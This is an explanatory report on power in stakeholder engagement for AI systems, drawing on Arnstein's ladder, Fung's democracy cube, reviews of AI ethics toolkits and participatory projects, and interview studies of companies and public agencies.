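# Power and participation in stakeholder engagement for AI systems

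## What do stakeholder engagement and participation mean, and where does power come in?

Stakeholder engagement is organised contact between an institution and the people with a stake in what it does. In artificial intelligence, it includes public comment periods, user surveys, workshops with patients or tenants, citizens' panels and, occasionally, arrangements that give outsiders a vote. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, calls it "an expansive term" in its *Global Task Force Operating Assumptions on Stakeholder Engagement*. According to *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, every major AI lab now runs some form of public consultation, but most participatory projects ask people only about narrow details. The field's vocabulary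 tends to blur the difference between being consulted and having the power to decide.

The stakeholders of an AI system are all the people who can shape it or whom it affects. If a school plans to use AI software to mark essays, they include the vendor, the head teacher, the teachers who will run the program, and the pupils, who may never open it but whose grades it will produce. An affected community is a group of people whose lives a system or its infrastructure changes, and who are outside the organisation that builds or runs it. These people are often not users. In *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023), the research institute Data & Society gives the example of policing technology, which officers use but whose results other people live with.

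Engagement is any organised contact with stakeholders. Even a letter telling parents that software will mark the mock exams counts. Consultation means asking for views while keeping the decision, as when the school sends round a questionnaire and then decides for itself. Co-design means working with stakeholders on the design itself, usually within a goal that somebody else has already set. Teachers might work out with the vendor's designers how the program should flag a doubtful grade, but not whether software should mark essays at all. Participation is engagement through which people can influence a decision about the system. A panel of parents and teachers that can block the purchase participates in a large decision, while the teachers in the design session participate in a small one. Consultation can also be participation if the answers change something, but the people who filled in the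 questionnaire cannot ensure that they do.

Many authors use "participation" loosely, for everything from being given a leaflet to holding a veto. The best-known attempt to classify these activities is more than fifty years old and is about American cities.

### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, defines citizen participation as citizen power and ranks what officials offered residents on eight rungs, according to how much power they gave away. The paper draws on urban renewal, the anti-poverty programmes and Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods where Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation. Federal rules called for residents to take part in such programmes, but residents had learned to distrust the invitation because earlier urban renewal schemes had cleared so many black neighbourhoods that people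 called them "Negro removal".

Arnstein classed the bottom two rungs of her ladder as non-participation. On the first, manipulation, officials put people on advisory committees to win their support. In one example, residents sign a proposal for a $2 million-a-year service centre and learn after it opens that it only refers them to the same agencies across town as before. On the second, therapy, officials treat people's powerlessness as a personal defect. When a father complained to a local anti-poverty agency that a hospital doctor had sent his seriously ill baby home and the baby had died, the agency's board invited him to child-care sessions.

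The next three rungs are forms of tokenism. Informing, the third rung, is a one-way flow of information from officials to residents. In Providence, Rhode Island, black residents pointed out that a plan for six small playgrounds put four in the white district and two in theirs. An official replied with a technical lecture on costs per square foot, and the meeting endorsed the plan. Consultation, the fourth, invites opinions without assurance that they will be taken into account. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials told 300 residents that their presence was "participation in planning", then took a show of hands on each item of a grant proposal that residents had not helped to write. Placation, the fifth, gives a few hand-picked residents seats on a board where the other members can outvote them.

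Residents first gain a share of power at the sixth rung, partnership. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisers and planners, and a right to settle differences before any plan went to the city council. At the seventh rung, delegated power, residents have a dominant say. In New Haven, the sham vote had helped to convince people that they needed control, and the Hill neighbourhood's own corporation ended up with eleven of twenty-one board seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. At the top rung, citizen control, residents run a programme themselves, ideally with nobody between them and the source of funds. No Model Cities programme reached this rung, because city councils kept final approval by law.

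Of the first seventy-five Model Cities, about fifteen shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents forced the city to do so. Arnstein concluded that the powerless have generally had to take power because those who hold it seldom offer it. This is testimony from someone close to the fights, who chose the cases to make a point and called the ladder typology deliberately provocative. Arnstein also conceded that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the "have-nots" nor the powerful are a single bloc. Programmes on any rung may hire local people, either to use their skills or to buy their silence.

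### Is higher always better?

Maas and Moreno Inglés observe in *Beyond Participatory AI* that writers on participatory AI have mostly taken the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder as the standard to aim for. Archon Fung, a scholar of public policy at Harvard, thinks this is a mistake. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006), he objects that the ladder conflates how much influence people have with how much they ought to have. Sometimes advice is the right role for the public. One of Arnstein's own cases supports this. Planners in Denver assumed that residents whose local shops overcharged them needed lessons in shopping. Through consultation, the ladder's fourth rung, the residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

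Fung replaces the single scale with three questions, the first of which is who takes part. Open meetings tend to draw wealthier and better-educated people and those with strong views, so organisers may recruit from groups that would otherwise stay away, or pick participants at random. They may also rely on unpaid volunteers with a deep interest in the matter, or on paid representatives of organised interests. These volunteers and representatives are proxies, people or organisations that stand in for those affected. AI projects sometimes use a model as a proxy. Any proxy can be wrong about what the affected people want.

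Fung's next question is how participants communicate and decide. At a public hearing, most people listen and a few speak. Better-designed forums give participants briefings and time to form a view. Some groups then make a joint choice, by bargaining and voting or by reasoning towards agreement. Fung's last question is what authority the result has. At the lowest level, participants only learn something. At higher levels, they may sway public opinion, advise officials who have promised to listen, govern jointly with them, or make the decision themselves.

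Together, the answers place any process in what Fung calls the democracy cube, and different problems call for different places in it. If officials have merely lost touch with public opinion, a well-briefed random sample of people can correct this without formal power. If decision-makers systematically neglect some groups, advice is not enough. From 1989, Porto Alegre in Brazil moved decisions about the capital part of its budget from the city council to open neighbourhood assemblies. Poorer residents turned out more than richer ones because the money went on things like drains and housing. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75 to 98 per cent. Fung credits the assemblies, although the figures only compare the city before and after the change, with no comparison city.

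Fung and Arnstein agree more than the criticism suggests. Where exclusion is the problem, Fung expects officials to ignore recommendations that have no authority behind them, which is roughly what Arnstein saw happen. They disagree about how often exclusion is the problem. An engineer who doesn't know how wheelchair users cross a junction needs information from them, but a welfare office that saves money whenever its software rejects a claim may already know what claimants would tell it.

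### Two typologies made for AI

Machine learning adds a complication that neither of them had to face, because people can contribute to a system without knowing it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, therefore start with participation as work. Anyone who picks out pictures to pass a reCAPTCHA test is classifying images, and anyone who drives with Google Maps open is supplying traffic data, usually unpaid and with no say over the terms. Participation as consultation is short and episodic, such as a workshop, a design sprint or a one-off focus group. Participation as justice means long partnerships in which the community helps to set the direction. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), which compares this gradation to Arnstein's, describes justice as including a joint decision on whether to build a model at all.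 Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can achieve participation as justice, since the need to scale a product cheaply to new markets makes it hard to maintain lasting ties to any one place.

*Power to the People?*, by Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, classifies participation by purpose. Some participation is meant to improve a system's performance. Developers set small, fixed tasks such as labelling data, and the people doing them may never learn what the system is for. One research team hired young people who had been in gangs to interpret tweets that outsiders would misread. This probably improved the data, but the arrangement didn't guarantee any benefit to the young people's communities.

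Other participation aims to improve the design process, through surveys, user studies and co-design. People have some influence over the product, but the organisation sets the limits, and whether the product should exist is not up for discussion. The remaining purpose, collective exploration, puts a community's own needs first and leaves every question open, including whether to build the product at all. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days, enough to build speech recognition. They then refused to give the recordings to outside companies, because they held that Māori should build and benefit from whatever came of them. Birhane and colleagues say that collective exploration is rare in AI. It is slow and expensive, and the field values speed and measurable performance.

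The two papers disagree about whether solving a reCAPTCHA counts as participation. Sloane and colleagues argue that calling such work participation draws attention to what developers owe the people who do it. Birhane and colleagues hold that people participate only if they know they are participating, and warn against confusing participation with labour. If participation means influence over a decision, the second view is better, because a person clicking on traffic lights does not influence any decision. Developers may still owe that person something for the work.

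Both papers warn of participation washing, which means presenting token or extractive involvement as real influence. Often the involvement comes too late. Bondre, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, describes organisations that ask for community input only after they have settled the problem, the design and the technical approach. Testing whether people find an app easy to use is fine, provided that nobody later describes the test as giving the community a voice.

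### Three forms of power

People included in a discussion can still have little power, because power takes forms that a list of participants does not show. Political theorists commonly distinguish three forms.

The most visible kind of power is one side getting its way when two sides want different things. The political scientist Robert Dahl looked for this kind of power in New Haven in a 1961 study and concluded that no single elite ran the city, since different groups won on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz answered a year later that some grievances are never contested, because powerful people also set the agenda. At the Model Cities meeting that Arnstein described, also in New Haven, residents could vote on every item of the proposal, but somebody else had written the list of items.

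In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes added a further form of power, which a textbook from SLCC Pressbooks calls preference shaping. People may want what suits the powerful, or may never think of wanting anything else. Arnstein gives a mild example in which repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small neighbourhood playgrounds. Most of them had answered without knowing their options, and guessed that a small request stood the best chance. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower.

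In the school with the essay-marking software, whoever signs the contract has deciding power, and whoever leaves "no software" off the questionnaire has agenda power. Parents who have heard for years that AI in classrooms is inevitable may ask only for a fair version of it, even though nobody at the school has silenced them.

That last form is the hardest to prove. Parents who say they are content may be content, and an observer who insists that power has shaped their wishes is claiming to know their interests better than they do. The anthropologist James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and caste, raised a different doubt. He argued that subordinate people often see their position clearly but voice their dissent only where it is safe. Whether power has shaped people's wishes or they are hiding their dissent, quiet agreement at a meeting that the powerful convene is weak evidence of consent.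 A partial test is to tell people what else is possible and ask them again.

### From bargaining to method

Many of the workshop techniques now used on AI projects come from participatory design, which began among people who already had some power. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to investigate the computers arriving in its members' workplaces. According to *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994), the project ran from 1971 to 1973 and led to technology agreements, textbooks and training courses. The computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the union on a national agreement that gave unions rights in the design and introduction of new workplace technology.

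The DEMOS project in Sweden (1975 to 1979) followed the same pattern. Workers at a locomotive repair shop objected to the time that a new planning system allowed for each task. *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) describes how the union, with researchers' help, ran its own investigation of the shop's production planning and used the findings to form its bargaining positions with management. Ehn, who took part in several of these projects, traces them in *Scandinavian Design* to a commitment to industrial democracy.

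The techniques that spread came largely from a later project, UTOPIA (1981 to 1984), in which newspaper graphics workers tried out future equipment using mock-ups, with paper boxes standing in for the mouse and the laser printer. By the mid-1990s, large software companies had accepted that they should design with users, but the labour agreements that had given the original participants real control did not spread with the techniques. Bjerknes and Bratteteig describe this as a move from politics to ethics, in which democracy at work became, from the mid-1980s, a matter for the individual developer's conscience. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that something similar happened to Arnstein's ladder when design researchers adopted it as a scoring scheme and largely dropped its argument that communities need authority of their own.

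The Norwegian metalworkers had independent power, the ability to stop or change a decision without relying on the organisation's goodwill. Such power can come from law, a union or ownership, but it does not make a process fair to everyone. UTOPIA served the graphics workers, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little sign in its agreements of the interests of the typists, women whose jobs the new technology also affected. Overall, they judge that user participation had only a limited effect on democracy in working life, even where it gave people more control over their own tasks.

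### "Power-aware" engagement

The phrase "power-aware engagement" has no settled definition. Partnership on AI makes a related point, warning that engagement that ignores power asymmetries can do more harm. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law prefers "meaningful engagement", which it contrasts with superficial consultation in *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect*, but neither term specifies how much power must shift.

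In this report, engagement is power-aware if organisers plan it from an analysis of who can decide, who can block and who can walk away, and either change this distribution of power or say openly that the engagement does not change it. The second option leaves room for Fung's point that advice is sometimes the proper role. For example, a school that has already bought marking software can still ask pupils how appeals should work, as long as it tells them that the purchase is final. The second option also makes the definition easy to satisfy, since an organisation that shares no power and admits it would pass, but the admission at least lets people judge whether taking part is worth their time.

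## How far does practice fall short of what AI ethics promises?

The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, a risk-management guide for governments that use AI, describes effective community engagement as "people-centered, partnerships-driven, and power-aware", but does not explain how to become aware of power or what to do about it. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) quote this passage in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* as one of the few mentions of power they found in AI ethics toolkits. Other researchers have since looked for the same gap between promise and practice in companies' working habits and in published AI projects, and it appears much larger in some studies than in others.

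### What the toolkits left out

An AI ethics toolkit is a package of code, checklists, worksheets or exercises meant to help people deal with ethical problems in the systems they build or buy. In May and June 2021, Wong and colleagues collected toolkits from earlier surveys and by searching Google for phrases such as "AI fairness toolkit", as a developer might. They found 57 candidates and kept 27, dropping those made for classrooms, those without concrete guidance and those that hardly anyone seemed to use. They aimed for variety rather than a representative sample. Technology companies were involved in making 16 of the 27.

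The three researchers first sorted the toolkits by source, audience and purpose. Each then read a third of them closely and pulled out passages about values, users and other stakeholders, the work involved, and the workplace where it would be done. Together they grouped the passages into themes.

Most of the toolkits that Wong and colleagues studied called for wide engagement but provided technical tasks for data scientists. Microsoft's Harms Modeling toolkit, for example, includes an instruction to seek more information from people whom a system might harm, but the suggested collaborators for its brainstorming exercise are developers, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers, who all help to build the product. Microsoft's Community Jury does bring in people whom a technology affects, with a "neutral" user researcher to make sure that everyone is heard. Wong and colleagues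 found no guidance in either toolkit on how to identify those people or how to work with them afterwards. Across the collection, the role of outsiders was mostly to raise concerns or provide input, which is consultation at best.

The toolkits offered equally little on hierarchy inside the company. Many were based on the assumption that a design changes once a data scientist reflects on it or a team discusses it. According to the AI ethics cards from the design firm IDEO, any team member should feel able to raise a "pause flag" when a feature does not seem human-centred. A flag only helps if the manager responsible for the launch has to stop for it, and earlier research had found that pressure to ship products quickly discourages staff from speaking up. One guide, from the company integrate.ai, did address hierarchy by making executives responsible for settling stalemates.

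A few toolkits were exceptions. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit gives community groups questions to ask policymakers and vendors about a particular automated system as part of a campaign. Design Ethically was the only toolkit of the 27 with resources for workplace organising. Wong and colleagues recommended that future toolkits support non-technical work, such as identifying stakeholders, and help developers talk with people who have no technical training. They also wanted toolkits to treat ethics as a problem for collective action, so that a worried engineer would not have to confront the organisation alone.

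The sample is more than five years old, so the findings are historical. The study also examined only documents, which may not reflect what teams do. A team may know its local community groups well despite having a poor toolkit, or may never open an excellent one.

A later and much larger review suggests that the imbalance lasted. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, started from 1,313 papers and ended with 226 tools, which they sorted by the people and the stages of development that each one addressed. Only 36.3 per cent of the tools came with any evidence that somebody had checked whether they were usable or effective, and a hypothetical case study was enough to count. Of these validated tools, 78.0 per cent addressed developers, 18.3 per cent addressed organisational leaders and 9.8 per cent addressed affected communities.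 (One tool can address several groups.)

Even the 9.8 per cent overstates the influence of affected communities. It includes Model Cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails, and giving people a document is what Arnstein called informing. Many of the other tools for affected communities concern monitoring, which starts after the system is running. Kuehnert and colleagues found only one validated tool for affected communities at the stage when an organisation decides whether AI is worth using at all. It was the Community Jury, which Wong and colleagues had faulted for its lack of guidance.

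The low figure for leaders also matters because leaders usually decide whether a project goes ahead, and a developer with a good checklist cannot make that decision for them. The review excluded tools intended for governments, so it may miss work such as the Situate AI Guidebook, which Anna Kawakami and colleagues published in 2024 to help public agencies discuss a proposed AI system with several groups at an early stage.

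### What companies involve people for

Toolkits are only one kind of guidance. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 documents from 29 organisations to find out what AI ethics promises more generally. The organisations included the OECD, UN bodies, government offices and campaign groups. The researchers left out companies' own guidelines so that they could compare the goals of non-commercial bodies with commercial practice.

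The documents contained five main reasons for involving stakeholders: to rebalance decision-making power, improve developers' understanding of the setting in which a system will work, help them anticipate risks, build public understanding and trust, and open systems to public scrutiny. A company could make progress on most of these through honest consultation, but it could not rebalance power that way.

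Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, mostly about one specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. The main reasons for involving stakeholders were commercial priorities, such as value for customers and compliance with rules. The researchers concluded that companies' established practices largely fail to serve the goals in the guidance. Software companies work with customers and users because this helps them sell better products. A company can therefore truthfully report extensive stakeholder involvement without ever speaking to people who are affected by its system but neither buy nor use it.

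The survey is the most direct comparison of promise and practice, but its sample is a weak point. The team recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the team had to identify them by related skills and self-reports. The survey also covered only the people who involve stakeholders, not the stakeholders themselves.

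### Eighty projects, mostly consultation

Practice ought to come closest to the promise in projects whose teams have chosen a participatory approach. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, searched computing and AI conferences for papers that described designing an AI system with participatory techniques, and found 80. Papers that only argued for or against participation did not count. (Michael Madaio also worked on the toolkit study, so the two do not come from wholly separate teams.)

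For each project, the researchers asked why the team wanted participation, what was open to discussion, who took part and in what form. They placed the answers on a four-level scale drawn from nine traditions of research on participation. At the bottom, a team consults people by asking for their preferences. Next, it includes them in discussing options somebody else set. Further up, it collaborates with them on new options. At the top, participants own the process and decide both the outcome and how to reach it.

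Most of the 80 projects offered only limited participation. In 68, the team gathered people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those 68 did so only once. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, for example how a system explains its outputs. Only eight let them comment on the model itself, such as which features it should use or how high a score should trigger a decision, and only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Project leads picked the participants in 74 projects, and three projects kept community members involved from beginning to end.

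No project let participants rule out AI, but the search was for papers about designing an AI system. If a community had talked a team out of building one, the team would probably not have written such a paper.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed twelve researchers who had written the papers. Many had wanted to do more than their time and budgets allowed. One said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," but thought two hours was still better than nothing.

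Some teams used proxies instead of the people affected. On one educational project, teachers played children to help design how a robot should behave. For a health counselling chatbot, trained actors played patients. An interviewee in industry had consulted colleagues who shared a background with the intended users, but admitted that people who work at technology companies are "strange in different ways". On other projects, user experience specialists talked to the participants. This helped participants without technical training follow the discussion, but it could also keep them away from the engineers. One researcher recalled hardly getting to speak to the participants.

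Other teams used a model as the proxy. They trained it on a series of choices each participant had made, then used its predictions as that person's votes. This saves people from voting a hundred times a day, but it assumes their preferences don't change. On one project to allocate resources, many participants finished the exercise with priorities very different from those they had started with. Someone who at first wanted resources close to home might start to wonder, after comparing enough cases, whether poverty elsewhere should count for more. Predictions from a model trained halfway through the exercise would have conflicted with that person's later views.

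According to Kallina and colleagues, a separate review by Corbett, Denton and Erete found a similar pattern when it placed academic AI projects on Arnstein's ladder. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined recruitment in 37 projects. Researchers usually made first contact, and they mostly recruited a system's users or the people who created and labelled its data. Some teams left out people with a less direct connection. For example, patients had no part in designing a tool for the healthcare workers who treat them. These findings only partly confirm the pattern, because Kim and colleagues took some of their projects from earlier reviews, including the one by Delgado and colleagues. They also found that many papers did not record how participants were recruited.

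Their interviews also show whether anyone ended up with a working system, which a count of workshops cannot. Three of the five researchers they interviewed reported that non-profits were no longer using the algorithms built for them. In some cases the project had ended and the researchers had moved to other universities. The sample is tiny, and some partners gained in other ways, such as funding or better data collection. Still, even a well-run design process does little for a community if nobody maintains the result.

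### A more hopeful atlas

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, and its pattern looks almost the reverse of that in Delgado's review. Community-led work is the largest group, with 39 projects, followed by co-design with 26 and participatory governance with 22. Only six are public consultations. People had a role in formulating the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57, with many projects counted at more than one stage. Those 85 projects make up about 65 per cent of the atlas, whereas only 10 per cent of the projects in Delgado's review involved people in shaping scope and purpose.

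Most of the contrast probably comes from how the two teams chose and labelled their projects. Participation may also have improved, as the atlas runs to early 2026 and 96 of its projects began in 2021 or later.

The atlas includes only projects with a documented mechanism through which affected people, their representatives or front-line staff can influence decisions. User testing without such influence does not qualify. Delgado and colleagues accepted any paper that reported designing an AI system with participatory techniques, even a single round of interviews. Much of the work in their review would therefore not qualify for the atlas. Mere consultation is rare in the atlas, as expected, because its projects were selected for giving people more influence than that.

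The atlas also favours unusual cases. It builds on 95 projects that Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, chose for variety rather than completeness. They looked for projects that added a new region, method, theoretical approach or form of participation, and stopped when they found no more. This rule makes common kinds of project look rarer than they are, because a twentieth workshop with an app's users adds much less variety than the first project a community runs for itself. Mushkani then added more cases, partly to broaden the coverage of governance, such as cities' public registers of the algorithms they use. This will have raised the governance figures.

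The same activity can be classified differently in the two collections. "Public consultation" in the atlas is a type of project, while "consult" on Delgado's scale means that people had little say. A series of workshops could enter the atlas as co-design and still sit at the consulting end of the scale. Delgado's team searched for "co-design", so their review includes projects with that label. Magana Arango and Shilton list role-play among the ways participants have helped define a problem, while Delgado and colleagues list it among the ways to draw out preferences. One afternoon of role-play could therefore count towards the 85 in the atlas or the 68 in the review. The 85 also measures where people had a way to exert influence, not how often they changed anything by using it.

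Finally, the atlas depends on public documents, which Mushkani found mainly through searches in English and German. Projects with a communications team are easier to find than local groups without a website. Four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the 131 entries. Mushkani grades the evidence for each project, giving 98 the top grade and 25 the lowest, and warns that the totals describe the dataset, not the whole field. *The Right to AI* (2025), an earlier paper Mushkani co-wrote, was less hopeful. It looked at nine participatory projects and found that many put sharing knowledge ahead of sharing power.

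Delgado's review has the opposite bias. It searched computing conferences, where community groups have little reason to publish, so it will miss many of the projects they lead. The review is the better guide to what AI researchers usually mean by "participatory", while the atlas is better evidence that other arrangements exist. Neither can show what share of all AI projects give outsiders any power, because both leave out systems whose makers invited nobody to participate.

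Few projects in either collection gave people a say in the model itself, and this agreement is more convincing because the collections are biased in opposite directions. In the atlas, nine of the 131 projects involved people in model development and 16 in model training. In Delgado's review, eight of the 80 let people comment on the model. The categories do not match exactly, but the pattern holds even among projects selected for giving people influence.

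Participation in building a model can matter because some modelling choices are about values. For example, if an agency lowers the score at which a system flags a claim as fraud, it will catch more fraud but also accuse more honest people. A person whose benefits have stopped may care more about whether the agency should use software at all, but participants can have a say in modelling choices too. In WeBuildAI, a project with the non-profit 412 Food Rescue, participants weighed fairness against efficiency in distributing donated food. They scored the factors that the algorithm should consider, then looked at visualisations of the resulting models and chose the one closest to their own beliefs.

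## Why do organisations that invite participation rarely share decisions?

The people who run workshops with patients or tenants seldom decide what the system will do. AI ethics toolkits mostly ignore this difference in rank, and few researchers have studied it from inside an AI company. Researchers who have studied it inside companies and public agencies describe staff who often want to give outsiders more say but lack the authority.

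### What company staff reported in 2022

Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people for *Going public* between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine were practitioners at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were outside experts. The researchers worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies.

ChatGPT came out halfway through Groves and colleagues' interviews, so their study is dated. Their sample was also small and probably sympathetic to participation. They sent 47 personal invitations, many to people with a known interest in the subject, and three of those who agreed to talk refused to be quoted. These interviewees should have had more participation to report than the rest of the industry, yet most listed methods they had heard of but not used. They most often mentioned asking outside experts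 for feedback on a product. Groves and colleagues concluded that the companies' piecemeal efforts gave participants no power over decisions.

One reason is that building a relationship with a community takes time and money long before the company sees any benefit, and that benefit is hard to quantify. One interviewee wanted to do more participatory work but expected that making language models truthful would take priority. Many practitioners also had no background in social science or community work.

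It was also unclear who was responsible for participation. Projects tended to start when a team ran into a particular design problem, and companies did not reward the people who took them on. Overstretched staff had no time to find colleagues who had already tried something similar.

Some practitioners held back from deeper engagement because they doubted that they could do it well and feared exploiting marginalised people for a company's profit. These concerns are reasonable, but holding back leaves decisions with the company.

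Companies also had little reason to be open about the work, since publishing a method might give away something valuable or attract bad publicity. Participation was also harder when a product had no clear context of use. A team with a specific product could ask people specific questions, but one interviewee recalled an unfocused public discussion of AI models in general that the company did not find useful.

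None of these obstacles explains the experience of one interviewee at a large company, who was satisfied with the funding and support for participatory work. That support came with pressure for particular results, and on one project the instruction was to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants.

### From a fixed goal to a late workshop

Companies have become more practised at responsible AI since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners that appeared up to August 2025. Awareness had grown and the work had become more routine. Practitioners had begun to engage users, domain experts and the people who label data, but often still lacked training and support from their organisations. The survey and interviews by Kallina and colleagues help explain how outsiders can take part in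 a project and still have little influence over it.

The lack of shared decision-making starts with the system's objective. None of the ten interviewees had set an objective together with the system's intended users or the people it would affect. In nearly every case, the company's or client's management had imposed it. Three interviewees did use outside input to check whether the objective was worth pursuing, which at least leaves room for dropping it.

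Organisations then spend their time and money on the goal. At the company in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), seven of eight people surveyed after a workshop agreed that AI governance competes with product quality for limited time and resources. The company's AI governance officer had scheduled the workshop within a strategy meeting that remote developers were already coming to headquarters to attend. The participants were colleagues, and people outside a company have a weaker claim on its time.

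The staff who know most about engagement have little say over whom to involve. When Kallina and colleagues asked who decides this, 44 per cent of respondents named the developer team, 35 per cent top executives and 35 per cent the legal team (they could name more than one). Only 14 per cent named somebody responsible for ethics, and 9 per cent named user experience researchers, whose job is to study how people use products. Developers therefore often choose whom to consult, but more senior staff have set the goal they consult people about.

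Organisations usually involve outsiders once they have something to show them. The most common methods were prototype tests (42 per cent) and usability tests (41 per cent), and eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late. Testers can get a confusing screen changed, but if they object to the whole idea, the company would have to discard finished work to act on their objection, and a manager may have to admit that approving it was a mistake.

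People with their own plans can then block stakeholders' comments. Eight interviewees saw possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what stakeholders might say, and seven saw conflicts with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. "People are managing egos and careers," one said. Another described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", similar to the instruction that Groves and colleagues had heard about two years earlier. When this interviewee identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, management replied that it would do "a bit" once bad press affected the numbers.

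Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, draw on earlier work by Lodato and DiSalvo to argue that participation mainly smooths a system's introduction if the real design happens elsewhere. For example, pupils who helped word the appeals form for essay-marking software may be less inclined to ask why software marks their essays at all.

### Vendors, funders and lawyers

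If profit were the only reason organisations keep decisions to themselves, a child welfare department should find it easier than a company to share them, because it has no product to sell. In *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people at three US public agencies: six agency leaders, six research and development staff, two leaders of frontline teams and two frontline workers. "Studying up" is the anthropologist Laura Nader's phrase for research on people with power. In part of each 90-minute session, participants imagined how their agency should make decisions about AI.

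An agency that buys its software may be unable to explain it or let anyone else change it. In one city, a council member noticed that a tool for rating road conditions favoured some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked why, the vendor refused to say because the information was proprietary. Stricter contracts can only help so much, because a vendor that dislikes the terms can sell to another city. Johnson, Silva, Leon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that procurement practices rooted in decades-old laws determine which AI a city buys and who has power over it afterwards.

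The federal government narrows the choice further. One researcher complained that the agency built tools to meet federal targets, whether or not those targets matched what the community needed, and said that colleagues were tired of hearing this complaint. Federal guidance on responsible AI was little help either, because following it often required specialist staff, such as algorithm auditors, whom a city does not have.

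Some lawyers advised agencies against building a new decision tool because its output could help someone suing the agency. Frontline workers feared that a lawyer would use a low risk score to argue for sending children home when the caseworkers who knew the family thought it unsafe.

Inside the agencies, leaders and developers tended to treat caseworkers' doubts as a misunderstanding. They talked about "convincing" frontline staff, who they believed were afraid of losing their jobs or did not understand algorithms. The frontline staff had more practical worries, namely that a tool is only as good as the data busy caseworkers enter, and that entering it consistently is extra work.

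These workers joined at the pilot stage, after others had decided what the model would predict and whether staff could use their own discretion. One said that colleagues were running the tool without really assessing it. They may have had no time, not known what feedback the developers wanted, or been afraid of insulting them. A developer could easily mistake their use of the tool for approval.

Doubts carried more weight when they came from somebody senior. One agency built a tool to score the risk in reports of possible child maltreatment, but never used it because a director objected. The director, who was from a minority and had been a teenage parent, had once dealt with child services and wondered how the algorithm would have affected their own family. The manager who told the story thought the director was wrong and that the tool would have rated the family as low risk. The objection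 stopped the tool because it came from a director, whereas a parent with the same history who was invited to a workshop could only have raised a concern.

Some agency staff did want to involve families. One agency already took advice on ethics from a committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. Staff at another were discussing whether they could hold sessions after working hours and pay people to attend. But one participant said that letting the community shape a predictive model "still feels a little foreign".

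Three of the 19 agencies that Kawakami and colleagues identified as suitable took part, and the researchers' contacts there determined whom they could interview. The researchers think these agencies may be ahead of most. Because the sample included so few frontline staff, the study is better evidence of how leaders see caseworkers than of what caseworkers think.

### The people who make up the difference

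When an organisation has not planned for engagement, individuals often supply what is missing. *Participatory AI & Social Justice* (Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes participatory AI as a form of activism that takes time, money and emotional effort from both researchers and participants. The claim is plausible, but the paper is a five-page proposal for a conference panel that relies on earlier work for this claim and presents no new data. Pandey and Saxena nevertheless cite it as research that documents the burden.

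Interview studies support parts of the claim. Some people who declined to take part in Groves and colleagues' study cited burnout. Nearly all of Kallina's interviewees saw themselves as mediators who advocated for outside stakeholders within limits their employer had set. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), practitioners who ran participatory work felt their efforts were hollow.

Kim and colleagues report that community organisations also need money for their own staff and for the extra work of coordination, and may not have the capacity to take part at all. One researcher they interviewed questioned how much time to spend on projects that made little use of technical expertise, and suggested that open-source work might do more good for the same effort.

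Relying on personal commitment makes engagement easy to end. If a series of workshops depends on one researcher working evenings, it stops when that person burns out or changes jobs, and nobody in charge has to cancel it.

### Incentives, skill or reputation?

Organisations often fail to engage stakeholders because their staff lack the skills. Staff at companies and agencies said they did not know how to find the right people or work with them over a long period, and training would help. Lack of skill explains much less about whether organisations act on the results, because a better facilitator would bring management the same unwelcome findings. Nearly half of Kallina's interviewees said the main difficulty was getting colleagues to act on what they had learned from stakeholders.

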